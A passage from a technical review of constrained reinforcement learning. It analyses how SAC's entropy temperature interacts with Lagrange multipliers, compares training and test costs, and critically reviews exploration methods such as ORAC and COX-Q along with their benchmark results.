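Setting its slope in $m$ to zero gives $1 - 2\lambda m = 0$, and setting its slope in $\sigma$ to zero gives $\alpha/\sigma - 2\lambda\sigma = 0$. Hence

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2m}, \qquad \alpha = 2\lambda\sigma^2.$$

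| $\sigma$ | Entropy target | $m$ (average reward) | $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | Cost with sampled actions | Cost of the mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 5.03 | 2.41 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise alone brings the cost to the limit, so the mean must be zero. No finite $\lambda$ makes zero the best choice, because a slightly higher mean always adds more reward than penalty. The zero-duality-gap theorem does not cover this case, since it requires a policy with a cost strictly below the limit. Above $\sigma = 0.5$, no policy satisfies both constraints.

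### When the entropy target makes the limit unattainable

Suppose the entropy target requires $\sigma = 0.6$. The cost is then at least 0.36, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 by at least 0.11, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. A higher $\lambda$ favors a smaller $\sigma$, so $\alpha$ must also rise, to about $0.72\lambda$, to keep the entropy at its target. If both multipliers climb while cost stays level above the limit, the entropy target is worth checking.

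SAC's default target is much less demanding. For one action dimension it is −1, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.089 and adds 0.008 to the cost. However, the added cost can accumulate across dimensions. If the cost were the sum of the squared actions, the default target would make a limit of 0.25 unattainable with 32 or more dimensions.

The cost limit is easier to meet in tasks with many states, because SAC's target applies to average entropy. If actions lie between −1 and 1, a uniform policy has an entropy of 0.69. In a task with two equally common states, one harmless and one dangerous, the policy could act uniformly at random in the harmless state and have an entropy of −2.69 in the dangerous one. The average would still be −1, but $\sigma$ in the dangerous state would be about 0.016, compared with 0.089 if the entropy were −1 in both states. The limit is unattainable only if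 no way of dividing the randomness between states keeps the cost low enough.

A fixed temperature avoids the problem in the one-state example. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, distinguish between adding an entropy bonus with a fixed $\alpha$ and requiring a minimum entropy. With a fixed $\alpha$, the policy may give up as much randomness as the cost limit demands. The solution in the example is

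$$\lambda = \alpha + \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1},$$

which is finite for every $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, for instance, $\lambda$ is 2.41 and $\sigma$ settles at 0.46.

According to Yang and colleagues, a minimum entropy lets the policy become more deterministic than the entropy bonus does, and the designer doesn't have to choose $\alpha$. The worked example suggests, however, that how deterministic the policy becomes depends on the entropy target or the temperature, and that only the bonus lets the policy reduce its entropy further when the cost limit is tight.

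### How each multiplier shifts the other's solution

Noise doesn't change the average reward in the example, so $\alpha$ would be zero without the cost term. The temperature is positive only because $\lambda$ penalizes the cost that noise adds. A higher entropy target also raises the $\lambda$ needed to meet the same cost limit, from 1.02 at $\sigma = 0.1$ to 5.03 at $\sigma = 0.49$. A value of $\lambda$ tuned with one entropy target may therefore be wrong for another.

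The temperature $\alpha$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ also interact during training. Suppose the policy is at the $\sigma = 0.4$ solution when a run of costly episodes doubles $\lambda$ to 3.33. If the policy adapts before $\alpha$ does, the mean falls to 0.15, $\sigma$ falls to 0.28 and the cost drops to 0.10. The entropy is now below its target, so $\alpha$ rises until $\sigma$ is back at 0.4, and the cost climbs to 0.18 although $\lambda$ hasn't changed again. This could add to the oscillation that $\lambda$ causes by itself, but the example doesn't show how large the effect is in real training.

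The relative update speeds of the temperature $\alpha$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ probably matter. Ikemoto and Ushio set the learning rate of $\alpha$ 30 times higher than that of $\lambda$, so the temperature should usually keep up with gradual changes in the multiplier.

### Testing without sampling noise

Researchers often train SAC with sampled actions but test it with the policy's deterministic action. In the example, testing this way lowers the cost from 0.25 to 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.4$. The tested policy appears very safe, but its reward is only 0.30, when a deterministic policy could reach 0.50 within the same limit. The noise accounted for part of the allowed cost during training, and removing it at test time does not recover the lost reward.

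Removing noise can also raise cost. Suppose actions between 0.4 and 0.6 have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 samples actions in that range about 20% of the time, so always taking the mean action instead raises the expected cost per action from about 0.2 to 1.

Keswani and colleagues tested their agents with 30 deterministic rollouts. Their algorithm updates $\lambda$ from training episodes, in which the policy samples its actions, so removing this noise during testing may have contributed to the algorithm's low test costs. Its CVaR limit would also lower the average cost, so the size of the noise effect is unknown. Even with deterministic actions, SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on some tasks.

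### Hand-set noise in TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag

In TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag, the designer sets the exploration noise, which does not appear in the actor's loss, so changing $\lambda$ changes the mean action but not the amount of noise.

Whether the noise affects the solution depends on how the algorithm updates $\lambda$. If it uses measured training costs, the noise counts toward the limit, as in SAC-Lag. If it uses the cost critic's prediction for the deterministic action, the noise doesn't count. In the one-state example with $\sigma = 0.4$ and accurate critics, the results are:

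| Algorithm | Signal for $\lambda$ | Mean action | $\lambda$ | Training cost | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | Cost of sampled actions | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| TD3-Lag or DDPG-Lag | Measured training cost | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| TD3-Lag or DDPG-Lag | Critic, at the deterministic action | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The last version makes full use of the limit at test time but exceeds it throughout training. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot. Hand-set noise can also make the limit unattainable when $\lambda$ follows training costs, but the designer can reduce the noise.

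Ikemoto and Ushio compared the three algorithms on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to keep returning to two regions while using little fuel. SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag met the constraint threshold, while DDPG-Lag remained far below it. They attribute the difference to the twin critics, and SAC-Lag did worse on the constraint when they removed its second critic. TD3-Lag's success shows that the entropy term was not necessary on this task.

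The exploration noise for TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag had a long-run standard deviation of about 0.57 on actions between −1 and 1, whereas SAC-Lag's entropy target allowed a standard deviation as low as about 0.09. Ikemoto and Ushio did not vary either setting, so their experiments were not a controlled test of noise.

### Measured effects of temperature under a penalty

The most direct measurements of how temperature and safety interact use a fixed penalty instead of a learned $\lambda$. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that must avoid a set of failure states. In a small grid world with a cliff, for any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature made the policy unsafe. The penalty needed to keep the policy safe rose with the temperature, just as $\lambda$ rises with $\alpha$ in the worked example.

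The best policy under an entropy bonus gives every action some probability. If two actions are identical except for a penalty $p$ on one of them, the policy chooses the penalised action with probability $1/(1+e^{p/\alpha})$. With a penalty of 10, that is about 0.005% at $\alpha = 1$ but 12% at $\alpha = 5$. Massiani and colleagues prove that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, although a large enough one makes unsafe actions as rare as desired. Above some finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is always safe. A CMDP with a positive cost limit is less strict because it tolerates some unsafe actions.

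The entropy term can also make the most likely action safer. Next to the cliff, only three of the four moves are safe, so a completely safe policy has an entropy of at most $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ there, compared with $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ elsewhere. An agent rewarded for future entropy therefore tends to keep away from the edge.

Massiani and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained SAC at several fixed temperatures. In one task, the reward encouraged leaning a pendulum toward 40°, too far for the motor to hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright. When these agents took their most likely actions, they also withstood stronger disturbances, which the researchers added only during testing. A one-legged hopping robot became more robust too, but it moved more slowly, and training at higher temperatures sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

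These results agree with the worked example, where more training noise moves the mean action away from the costly region and lowers reward. They do not test how a learned $\lambda$ responds. Massiani and colleagues warn that minimum-entropy constraints and high temperatures can both make policies too conservative or prevent them from completing the task.

An ablation in a related setting also suggests that entropy can help. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed an entropy-like term from a SAC-based algorithm whose constraints apply to individual actions. The agent then struggled to learn in every environment, and violations increased in all but one. Poor learning may itself have caused the extra violations, so the result is weak evidence about how entropy affects a policy that has learned the task.

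### Meta SAC-Lag

Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, replace the entropy target with a rule that takes cost into account. Their algorithm first updates $\lambda$ and the actor as usual. It then calculates how a slightly different $\alpha$ would have changed the updated actor, and moves $\alpha$ in the direction that increases

$$Q_r(s_0,\bar a) - \lambda\,\big(Q_c(s_0,\bar a) - d\big),$$

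where $s_0$ is an initial state and $\bar a$ the actor's deterministic action there. This is a metagradient, a gradient taken through another learning step. The temperature starts at 1 and can't exceed it.

The rule removes the entropy floor that can make a cost limit unattainable. However, it evaluates the deterministic action, so it does not directly count the cost of noise. In the one-state example, $\alpha$ affects $\sigma$ but not the mean, so the metagradient would be zero however much cost the noise added. In a real network, $\alpha$ can also affect the mean, through shared weights and the squashing of actions.

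The cost critic's discount factor of 0.6 weakens the safety signal further. A failure ten steps after the start counts for only about 0.6% of an immediate one, before $\lambda$ multiplies it.

Meta SAC-Lag also learns the cost limit $d$, so it does not solve a CMDP with a limit fixed by the designer. Honari and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks in which a violation ended the episode. They compared it with SAC-Lag and with two versions of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO) built on SAC, which use a single critic for reward minus weighted cost. One RCPO version used the usual entropy target to set $\alpha$, and the other used an earlier metagradient rule. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, with average returns in brackets:

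| Task | SAC-Lag | RCPO, entropy target | RCPO, metagradient | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.42 (956) | 0.57 (691) | 0.91 (436) | 0.49 (813) |
| Closing a drawer | 0.69 (2.2) | 0.89 (−67.2) | 0.85 (−29.9) | 0.20 (63.1) |
| Driving in a circle | 0.10 (11.7) | 0.32 (12.7) | 0.24 (12.4) | 0.31 (13.8) |
| Pushing a box upright | 0.66 (−6.6) | 0.06 (6.6) | 0.007 (7.6) | 0.004 (7.5) |
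| Turning an egg | 0.21 (129) | 0.23 (122) | 0.17 (125) | 0.11 (115) |

Meta SAC-Lag had fewer violations than SAC-Lag on three tasks and more on two. Meta SAC-Lag changes both the cost limit and the temperature rule, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of $\alpha$.

The two RCPO versions provide a cleaner comparison because they used the same cost limits and starting multipliers and differed mainly in how they set $\alpha$. The metagradient version had fewer violations on four tasks, by at most 0.08, but on Humanoid it had violations in 91% of episodes, compared with 57% for the other version. Honari and colleagues give neither the number of runs nor the spread for these averages, so the results are weak evidence for either way of setting $\alpha$.

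In most tasks, Meta SAC-Lag lowered $\alpha$ below the value that the entropy target would have produced. Honari and colleagues interpret this as the algorithm reducing exploration near a safe solution to prevent further violations. The timing is consistent with their interpretation, but the cost limit was also changing, and they did not test whether a lower $\alpha$ alone would have reduced violations.

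They also trained the algorithm on a physical robot arm that had to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into a cup, with collisions and spills counted as violations. The arm learned the task without any reward for smooth movement, and its results were comparable to those of policies trained in simulation. The constraint on spills reduced jerky motion but also lowered the success rate. The experiment shows that an algorithm with a learned temperature and a learned multiplier can work on hardware, but it had no SAC-Lag baseline on the robot, so it doesn't show whether the new temperature rule helped.

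## Exploration and the cost of gathering data

Gathering data can incur a higher constraint cost than running the finished policy. SAC's actions include random noise, the data also come from every earlier policy, and some algorithms explore with a different policy from the one they are learning. A low test cost therefore doesn't imply a low training cost.

### Training cost and test cost

Suppose training lasts 1,000 episodes and the cost limit is 25 per episode. The cost falls steadily from 200 to 10 over the first 200 episodes and then stays there. The final policy is well within the limit, but the agent exceeded the limit in about 184 episodes, by an average of 87.5.

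Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measure such violations as

$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is the episode cost of the policy after $t$ of $T$ training steps. In the example this is about 0.64, so the excess averaged 64% of the limit over the whole of training. They applied the measure to four on-policy algorithms. On a speed-limited humanoid, all four met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the whole limit on average. The fourth barely learned the task.

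An on-policy algorithm gathers data with the policy it is training, so its training and test costs should be similar at any given moment. Its early policies can still break the limit, as the CRAX results show, although Li and colleagues write that on-policy methods naturally satisfy the limit in both training and testing.

Off-policy algorithms add a second gap, because the policy that gathers data can differ from the one being tested at the same moment. OmniSafe's *Base Off-policy Algorithms* page lists training cost and test cost as separate log entries, and its test episodes use deterministic actions. The CRAX measure would not include this gap, because $C(t)$ comes from evaluation episodes and leaves out any cost that exploration adds.

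Many published comparisons report only the test cost. Liu and colleagues evaluated each method over 500 episodes after training, and the SAC version of SGPC had an average cost of 0.0 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Their tables omit the cost incurred while collecting the one to three million steps of data used to train each policy. This matters little in a simulator, but on a physical robot most of the damage could happen during those steps.

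### Exploring with a shifted policy

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) attributes inefficient exploration in SAC and TD3 to two features. The actor maximises a deliberately low estimate of reward, so it can settle on an action because the critics underestimate the alternatives. The noise is also symmetric around the policy's mean action, so the agent keeps sampling on both sides even though earlier policies have probably already explored one of them.

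Their remedy is a separate policy for gathering data, which favours actions that might be better than the critics predict. If the twin critics predict rewards of 40 and 50, SAC uses 40. The exploratory policy instead uses the mean of 45 plus $k$ times half the gap between the critics, which gives 65 at $k = 4$. Let $g$ be the gradient of this optimistic estimate with respect to the action, and let the current policy have mean action $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The exploratory policy keeps the covariance and moves the mean to

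$$\mu_E = \mu + \sqrt{2\delta}\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}}.$$

This shift maximizes a linear approximation of the estimate, given a limit $\delta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With a single action dimension, the mean moves $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations toward higher optimistic reward, however steep the slope is.

The agent recomputes the shift at every step and uses it only to choose actions. The resulting transitions go into the replay buffer, and the actor and critics learn from them as usual. Ciosek and colleagues argue that the limit on divergence makes catastrophically bad actions less likely. However, this limit restricts the change in the action, not the change in cost, and a small change in steering can cause a collision.

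### ORAC

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), which McCarthy and colleagues published in July 2025, adds cost to this exploration rule. It builds on Worst-Case SAC, and its learned policy still limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The exploratory policy follows the gradient of

$$Q_r^{+}(s,a) - \bar\lambda\,Q_c^{-}(s,a),$$

where $Q_r^{+}$ is a high estimate of reward and $Q_c^{-}$ a low estimate of CVaR. To obtain the low estimate, ORAC trains several quantile critics and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from each quantile. An action whose cost is uncertain therefore looks cheaper to the exploratory policy, so the agent is more likely to try it and find out.

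The weight on cost is

$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\;\lambda - (d - Q_c^{-})\big).$$

This is CAL's effective multiplier with a penalty strength of 1, applied to the optimistic cost of a single action. So the agent gives reward more weight relative to cost where it expects to be safe.

Anyone implementing ORAC should check the size of the shift, because the published formula multiplies the direction by $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt{2\delta}$. This produces a divergence of $\delta^2/2$, where the stated bound is $\delta$. McCarthy and colleagues reduce $\delta$ linearly from 4 to zero during training, so the mean action initially moves by four standard deviations and the divergence is 8, twice the bound.

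They first tested ORAC on GuardedMaze, the small maze where Worst-Case SAC sometimes failed to reach the goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The limit is 5 for the worst 5% of episodes. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, so it satisfies an ordinary CMDP limit but not the stricter one. The table gives the share of ten runs that learned the long path:

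| Guard present in | SAC-Lag | Worst-Case SAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of episodes | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% of episodes | 0% | 30% | 80% |

SAC-Lag took the short path every time, as expected of an algorithm that limits only average cost. ORAC found the long path in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for Worst-Case SAC, which is good evidence that optimism helps a cautious agent find it. McCarthy and colleagues had placed a small reward in one corner to encourage all the agents to explore the long path.

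McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC learned faster, but they counted each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs at the 15% setting, Worst-Case SAC averaged about 180,000 steps and ORAC about 230,000. At the 10% setting, Worst-Case SAC averaged about 250,000 and ORAC about 204,000. The maze results are therefore better evidence for ORAC's reliability than for its speed.

On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, the differences were smaller. These are averages from ten training runs, each tested for 100 episodes. The CVaR columns use the fraction that each algorithm was trained for:

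| Algorithm | PointGoal reward | PointGoal mean cost | PointGoal CVaR | PointButton reward | PointButton mean cost | PointButton CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 35.1 | 15.5 | – | 14.6 | 19.7 | – |
| Worst-Case SAC, worst half | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, worst half | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Worst-Case SAC, worst quarter | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
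| ORAC, worst quarter | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

SAC-Lag exceeded even the limit on average cost, while both cautious algorithms kept their average cost well below 10. ORAC met its CVaR limit in three of four cases and Worst-Case SAC in one, but by small margins. McCarthy and colleagues describe ORAC's reward of 11.2 on PointButton as significantly higher than Worst-Case SAC's 10.1, but the reported spreads are above 3 for both, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

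The method of estimating CVaR mattered more than the method of exploration. Both cautious algorithms in the table use a newer approximation of CVaR. In a separate test with five seeds, switching Worst-Case SAC to this approximation cut its CVaR on PointButton from 25.8 to 13.0. In the main test, adding ORAC's exploration lowered CVaR only from 11.9 to 9.6. The gain from exploration depended on the amount of optimism. McCarthy and colleagues tried two other levels of optimism for reward and two for cost, and all four left CVaR above the limit, though only slightly in one case.

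The last test was CityLearn, a simulated building whose controller must keep the temperature comfortable while using little grid electricity. Power cuts arrive at random, so a cautious controller should keep its battery charged. The limit was 720 for a month-long episode:

| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Average cost, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| Worst-Case SAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
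| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

ORAC recovered about 15% of the reward that Worst-Case SAC lost relative to SAC-Lag, and it still met the limit. During power cuts, it also kept the temperature within the comfort band more often than either of the other methods.

All of these costs come from test episodes. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is designed instead to produce a safe policy for deployment. Its exploratory policy can enter high-cost areas because the critics' estimates differ there.

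### How COX-Q limits exploration

COX-Q (Li and colleagues, March 2026) is also meant to control the training cost. Besides its quantile critics, it has an exploration rule that first sets the direction in which to shift the action and then the size of the shift.

If the predicted mean cost is within the limit, the agent follows $g_r$, the gradient of optimistic reward. Otherwise it starts with $g_r - \lambda g_c$, where $g_c$ is the gradient of optimistic cost. If a small step in that direction would lower reward or raise cost, the gradients conflict, and COX-Q replaces the direction with the nearest one that does neither.

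Take a robot with two motors, and let the policy's noise be independent with a standard deviation of 1 in each, so that $\Sigma$ drops out. More torque on the first motor raises both reward and cost, with slopes of 4 and 1. More torque on the second only raises cost, with a slope of 1. Then $g_r = (4, 0)$ and $g_c = (1, 1)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the starting direction is

$$(4,0) - (1,1) = (3,-1).$$

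The slope of cost along it is $1\times 3 + 1\times(-1) = 2$, so predicted cost would rise although it is already over the limit. To remove the conflict, COX-Q subtracts the part of the direction that points along $g_c$:

$$(3,-1) - \frac{2}{1^2+1^2}\,(1,1) = (2,-2).$$

The first motor still gets more torque, but the second gives up the same amount, so predicted cost stays level while reward rises. The outcome depends on $\lambda$:

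| $\lambda$ | Starting direction | Slope of reward | Slope of cost | Direction used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 12 | 2 | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (1, −3) | 4 | −2 | (1, −3) |
| 5 | (−1, −5) | −4 | −6 | (0, −5) |

At $\lambda = 3$, reward and cost do not conflict. At $\lambda = 5$, the cost term would lower reward, so COX-Q leaves the first motor unchanged and reduces only the second.

The step length depends on the slope of the mean cost estimate along the chosen direction. If predicted cost falls, the agent takes the longest step allowed. If it rises from below the limit, the agent stops where the prediction reaches the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and the direction is $(4, 0)$, along which cost rises by 4 per unit of step length. A step of 0.75 would bring the predicted cost to 11, so COX-Q shortens it to 0.5.

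If predicted cost is already above the limit and would rise further, the step length is zero and the agent samples from its ordinary policy. This makes the rule abrupt after a cost conflict. The projection holds the optimistic cost estimate constant, but the step length depends on the mean estimate, whose gradient differs slightly. In the example at $\lambda = 1$, a mean-cost gradient of $(0.9, 1)$ gives a slope of −0.2 and a full step, while $(1.1, 1)$ gives a slope of +0.2 and no step.

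Li and colleagues noticed a similar problem near the best policy, where the slope keeps changing sign and the shift becomes extra noise. They therefore also adjust the maximum step length using the cost of recent transitions, so the agent explores less when those costs are too high. The published formula has the opposite sign, which must be a misprint because it would lengthen the steps when costs are too high. The pseudocode also differs from the main text in using $g_r - \lambda g_c$ even when predicted cost is within the limit.

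To test the rule, Li and colleagues compared full COX-Q with two variants that kept its quantile critics, one without optimistic exploration and one that explored as ORAC does. On speed-limit tasks, both COX-Q's and ORAC's exploration rules raised training cost, but COX-Q kept it within the limit. The critics accounted for most of the improvement in reward over other algorithms. The paper gives the limit for these tasks as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix, so it is unclear how strict the test was.

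### Collisions while learning to drive

The driving experiment shows both costs most clearly. A simulated car had to overtake on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. Li and colleagues set the cost limit at 0.01 so that the agent would exceed it throughout training and the gradients would often conflict. They also turned off the adjustment of the maximum step length, because the adjustment would have eliminated exploration.

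Each algorithm trained for 512,000 steps and was then tested on 2,000 episodes per scenario. The on-policy baseline is PPO with a PID-updated multiplier. ORAC here uses COX-Q's quantile critics. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road during training, after the first 5,120 steps.

| Algorithm | Test collisions: overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Unsafe training events: overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
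|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy PPO | 331 | 183 | 195 | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 |
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 33 | 55 | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |

ORAC had fewer test collisions than SAC-Lag in every scenario but about twice as many unsafe events in training. On real roads, training ORAC instead of SAC-Lag would have caused thousands of extra accidents, which the test results alone don't show. ORAC's low collision count for overtaking partly reflects excessive caution, since it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking episodes, while COX-Q never did.

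COX-Q had roughly half to two-thirds fewer unsafe training events than ORAC. Both used the same kind of critics, so the difference probably comes from the exploration rule. But CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, had the fewest unsafe training events in all three scenarios. COX-Q outperformed CAL in testing, and its critics may account for much of that advantage.

Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per scenario, with the same random seed, because training took so long. The 2,000 test episodes measure each trained policy's performance fairly precisely, but another seed might have produced a different policy. The gap in training events between ORAC and COX-Q is large and appears in all three scenarios, so it is much stronger evidence of a difference between the algorithms than gaps such as 12 against 18 collisions.

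No algorithm came close to the cost limit of 0.01. At the intersection, COX-Q collided 12 times and left the road twice, for an average cost of 0.07 per episode. Its average cost for overtaking was about 0.5. Li and colleagues attribute the poor overtaking results to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

How training handles accidents also affects how useful the data are. When Li and colleagues let episodes continue after an accident, the car could stay off the road until time ran out, and the replay buffer filled with useless transitions. When they gave leaving the road a lower cost than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles.

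### When the critic matters more than the exploration rule

On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, training and test costs were similar whether the quantile critics were paired with COX-Q's exploration, ORAC's or neither. Li and colleagues found that the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on a task where the robot pushes a box. They suggest that most gradients were near zero because goals and hazards were sparse.

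Li and colleagues see the critics' early underestimation of cost as the main bottleneck on these tasks, and it also undermines COX-Q's exploration rule. If the limit is 10 and the true future cost is 16, but the critics predict 8, the agent follows reward alone. It may even take a longer step because the predicted cost is 2 below the limit. Li and colleagues propose replaying informative transitions more often to reduce the bias, but they have not tested this.

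A stronger guarantee needs more prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts with a conservative policy already known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or earlier data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, tracks the cost incurred so far in an episode and pessimistically estimates what the conservative policy would still incur. It switches to that policy when necessary to stay within the limit. It tries riskier behaviour in episodes simulated with a learned model of the environment. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER is safe throughout learning, which neither ORAC nor COX-Q can guarantee. However, a robot learning from scratch may have no safe policy to fall back on.

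## Measured sample efficiency and constraint satisfaction

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared seven off-policy algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five of the tasks limit a walking or running robot's speed, and in the other three a robot drives to goals or presses buttons while avoiding obstacles. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds, for one million steps on four of the speed tasks and three million on the other four tasks. They then ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes.

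The table shows the number of tasks on which the average test cost was within the limit. SAC-PID and TD3-PID update $\lambda$ with the PID rule. CVPO is an off-policy algorithm that re-solves for $\lambda$ at every update. The last three columns cover Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and PointGoal, which Liu and colleagues also ran at tighter limits.

| Algorithm | Limit 25, all eight tasks | Limit 25, four tasks | Limit 15, four tasks | Limit 5, four tasks |
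|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| TD3-Lag | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SAC-PID | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| TD3-PID | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CVPO | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| SGPC with SAC | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SGPC with TD3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At a limit of 25, the counts make SAC-Lag look worse than it was. Three of its four misses were small, with average costs of 25.9, 26.9 and 27.1. Even if all 500 test episodes were independent, each of these averages would be within 1.3 standard errors of the limit. A Lagrangian algorithm that works well often ends with its cost close to the limit, so its average can fall on either side by chance. With a tolerance of 10%, SAC-Lag and TD3-PID would pass on seven tasks, TD3-Lag and SAC-PID on six, and CVPO on all eight.

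The failures at a limit of 5 are harder to dismiss. TD3-Lag had an average cost of 390 on Hopper, 78 times the limit. The standard deviation was 118, which is too small for any of the five runs to have come close to the limit. Yet at a limit of 15, its cost on the same task was only 7.3.

Rewards varied just as erratically. A tighter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, but SAC-PID's average reward on Ant rose from 1,618 to 2,829 when the limit fell from 25 to 15, then dropped to 1,263 at a limit of 5. With five seeds, a reward difference of 1,000 between two algorithms on this task may therefore mean little.

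SGPC, which guides the actor toward nearby actions with lower predicted cost, met the limit in every test in the table. For the TD3 version, this usually came with lower reward. At a limit of 25, it earned less than TD3-Lag on seven of the eight tasks, although TD3-Lag exceeded the limit on three of those seven. The SAC version earned more than SAC-Lag on five tasks.

The comparison somewhat favours SGPC because the Lagrangian and PID baselines used OmniSafe's default settings. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, chose the number of candidate actions separately for speed and navigation tasks. With the navigation setting, the SAC version would have exceeded the limit on Hopper.

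### How an average can hide a failed run

SAC-Lag exceeded the cost limit by the most on HalfCheetah, where its cost was 195 with a standard deviation of 389. One run with a cost of about 976 and four with a cost near zero would produce almost exactly these figures. Unconstrained SAC has a cost of about 982 on this task, so four runs probably stayed well below the limit, while the constraint had almost no effect in the fifth.

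The rewards fit the same explanation, since one run near 10,200 and four near 1,600 would give their mean of 3,322 and standard deviation of 3,430. The failed run is therefore probably why SAC-Lag has the highest average reward of the seven algorithms on HalfCheetah.

In OmniSafe's own benchmark, SAC-Lag had a cost of 0.0 on HalfCheetah, with no variation, and a reward of 2,834. Both results used the same library, cost limit and number of training steps, and both can be right. If one run in ten fails, five seeds will include no failures 59% of the time, and ten seeds 35% of the time. The number of runs that met the limit would be more useful here than the mean and standard deviation.

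### On-policy algorithms with the same amount of data

Liu and colleagues also trained two on-policy algorithms for the same number of steps. One was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The other was Constrained Update Projection (CUP), which improves reward first and then moves the policy back toward the constraint. These are average rewards on six of the eight tasks, with average costs in brackets:

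| Task | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 20.6 (21.3) | 23.5 (24.1) | 7.1 (19.4) | 9.9 (18.5) |
| CarGoal | 34.8 (25.9) | 29.9 (27.3) | 12.1 (29.6) | 17.2 (11.9) |
| PointButton | 32.6 (26.9) | 34.7 (16.5) | 12.0 (31.1) | 6.9 (24.4) |
| Ant | 1,331 (22.1) | 2,540 (20.0) | 2,369 (35.2) | 2,164 (51.5) |
| Hopper | 932 (17.1) | 1,096 (72.9) | 1,105 (61.1) | 1,386 (10.9) |
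| Walker2d | 921 (27.1) | 2,680 (14.1) | 1,520 (44.9) | 2,136 (119.4) |

On the three navigation tasks, the off-policy algorithms earned between 1.7 and 5 times as much reward as the on-policy ones from the same data. Their advantage was less clear on the speed tasks. CPO and CUP earned more than SAC-Lag on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, but mostly while exceeding the cost limit. The exception was CUP on Hopper, which stayed within the limit and earned more than every off-policy algorithm in the study, including both versions of SGPC.

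CPO met the cost limit on two of the eight tasks and CUP on six. Liu and colleagues caution that both were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. In a separate benchmark, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, CPO had a higher reward after ten million steps on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d than Liu and colleagues measured after one million, and its costs were between 5 and 22 instead of between 30 and 61. Comparing algorithms after equal numbers of steps therefore tests how fast they learn, but gives little evidence of how well an on-policy algorithm eventually meets the limit.

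### On-policy algorithms with more data

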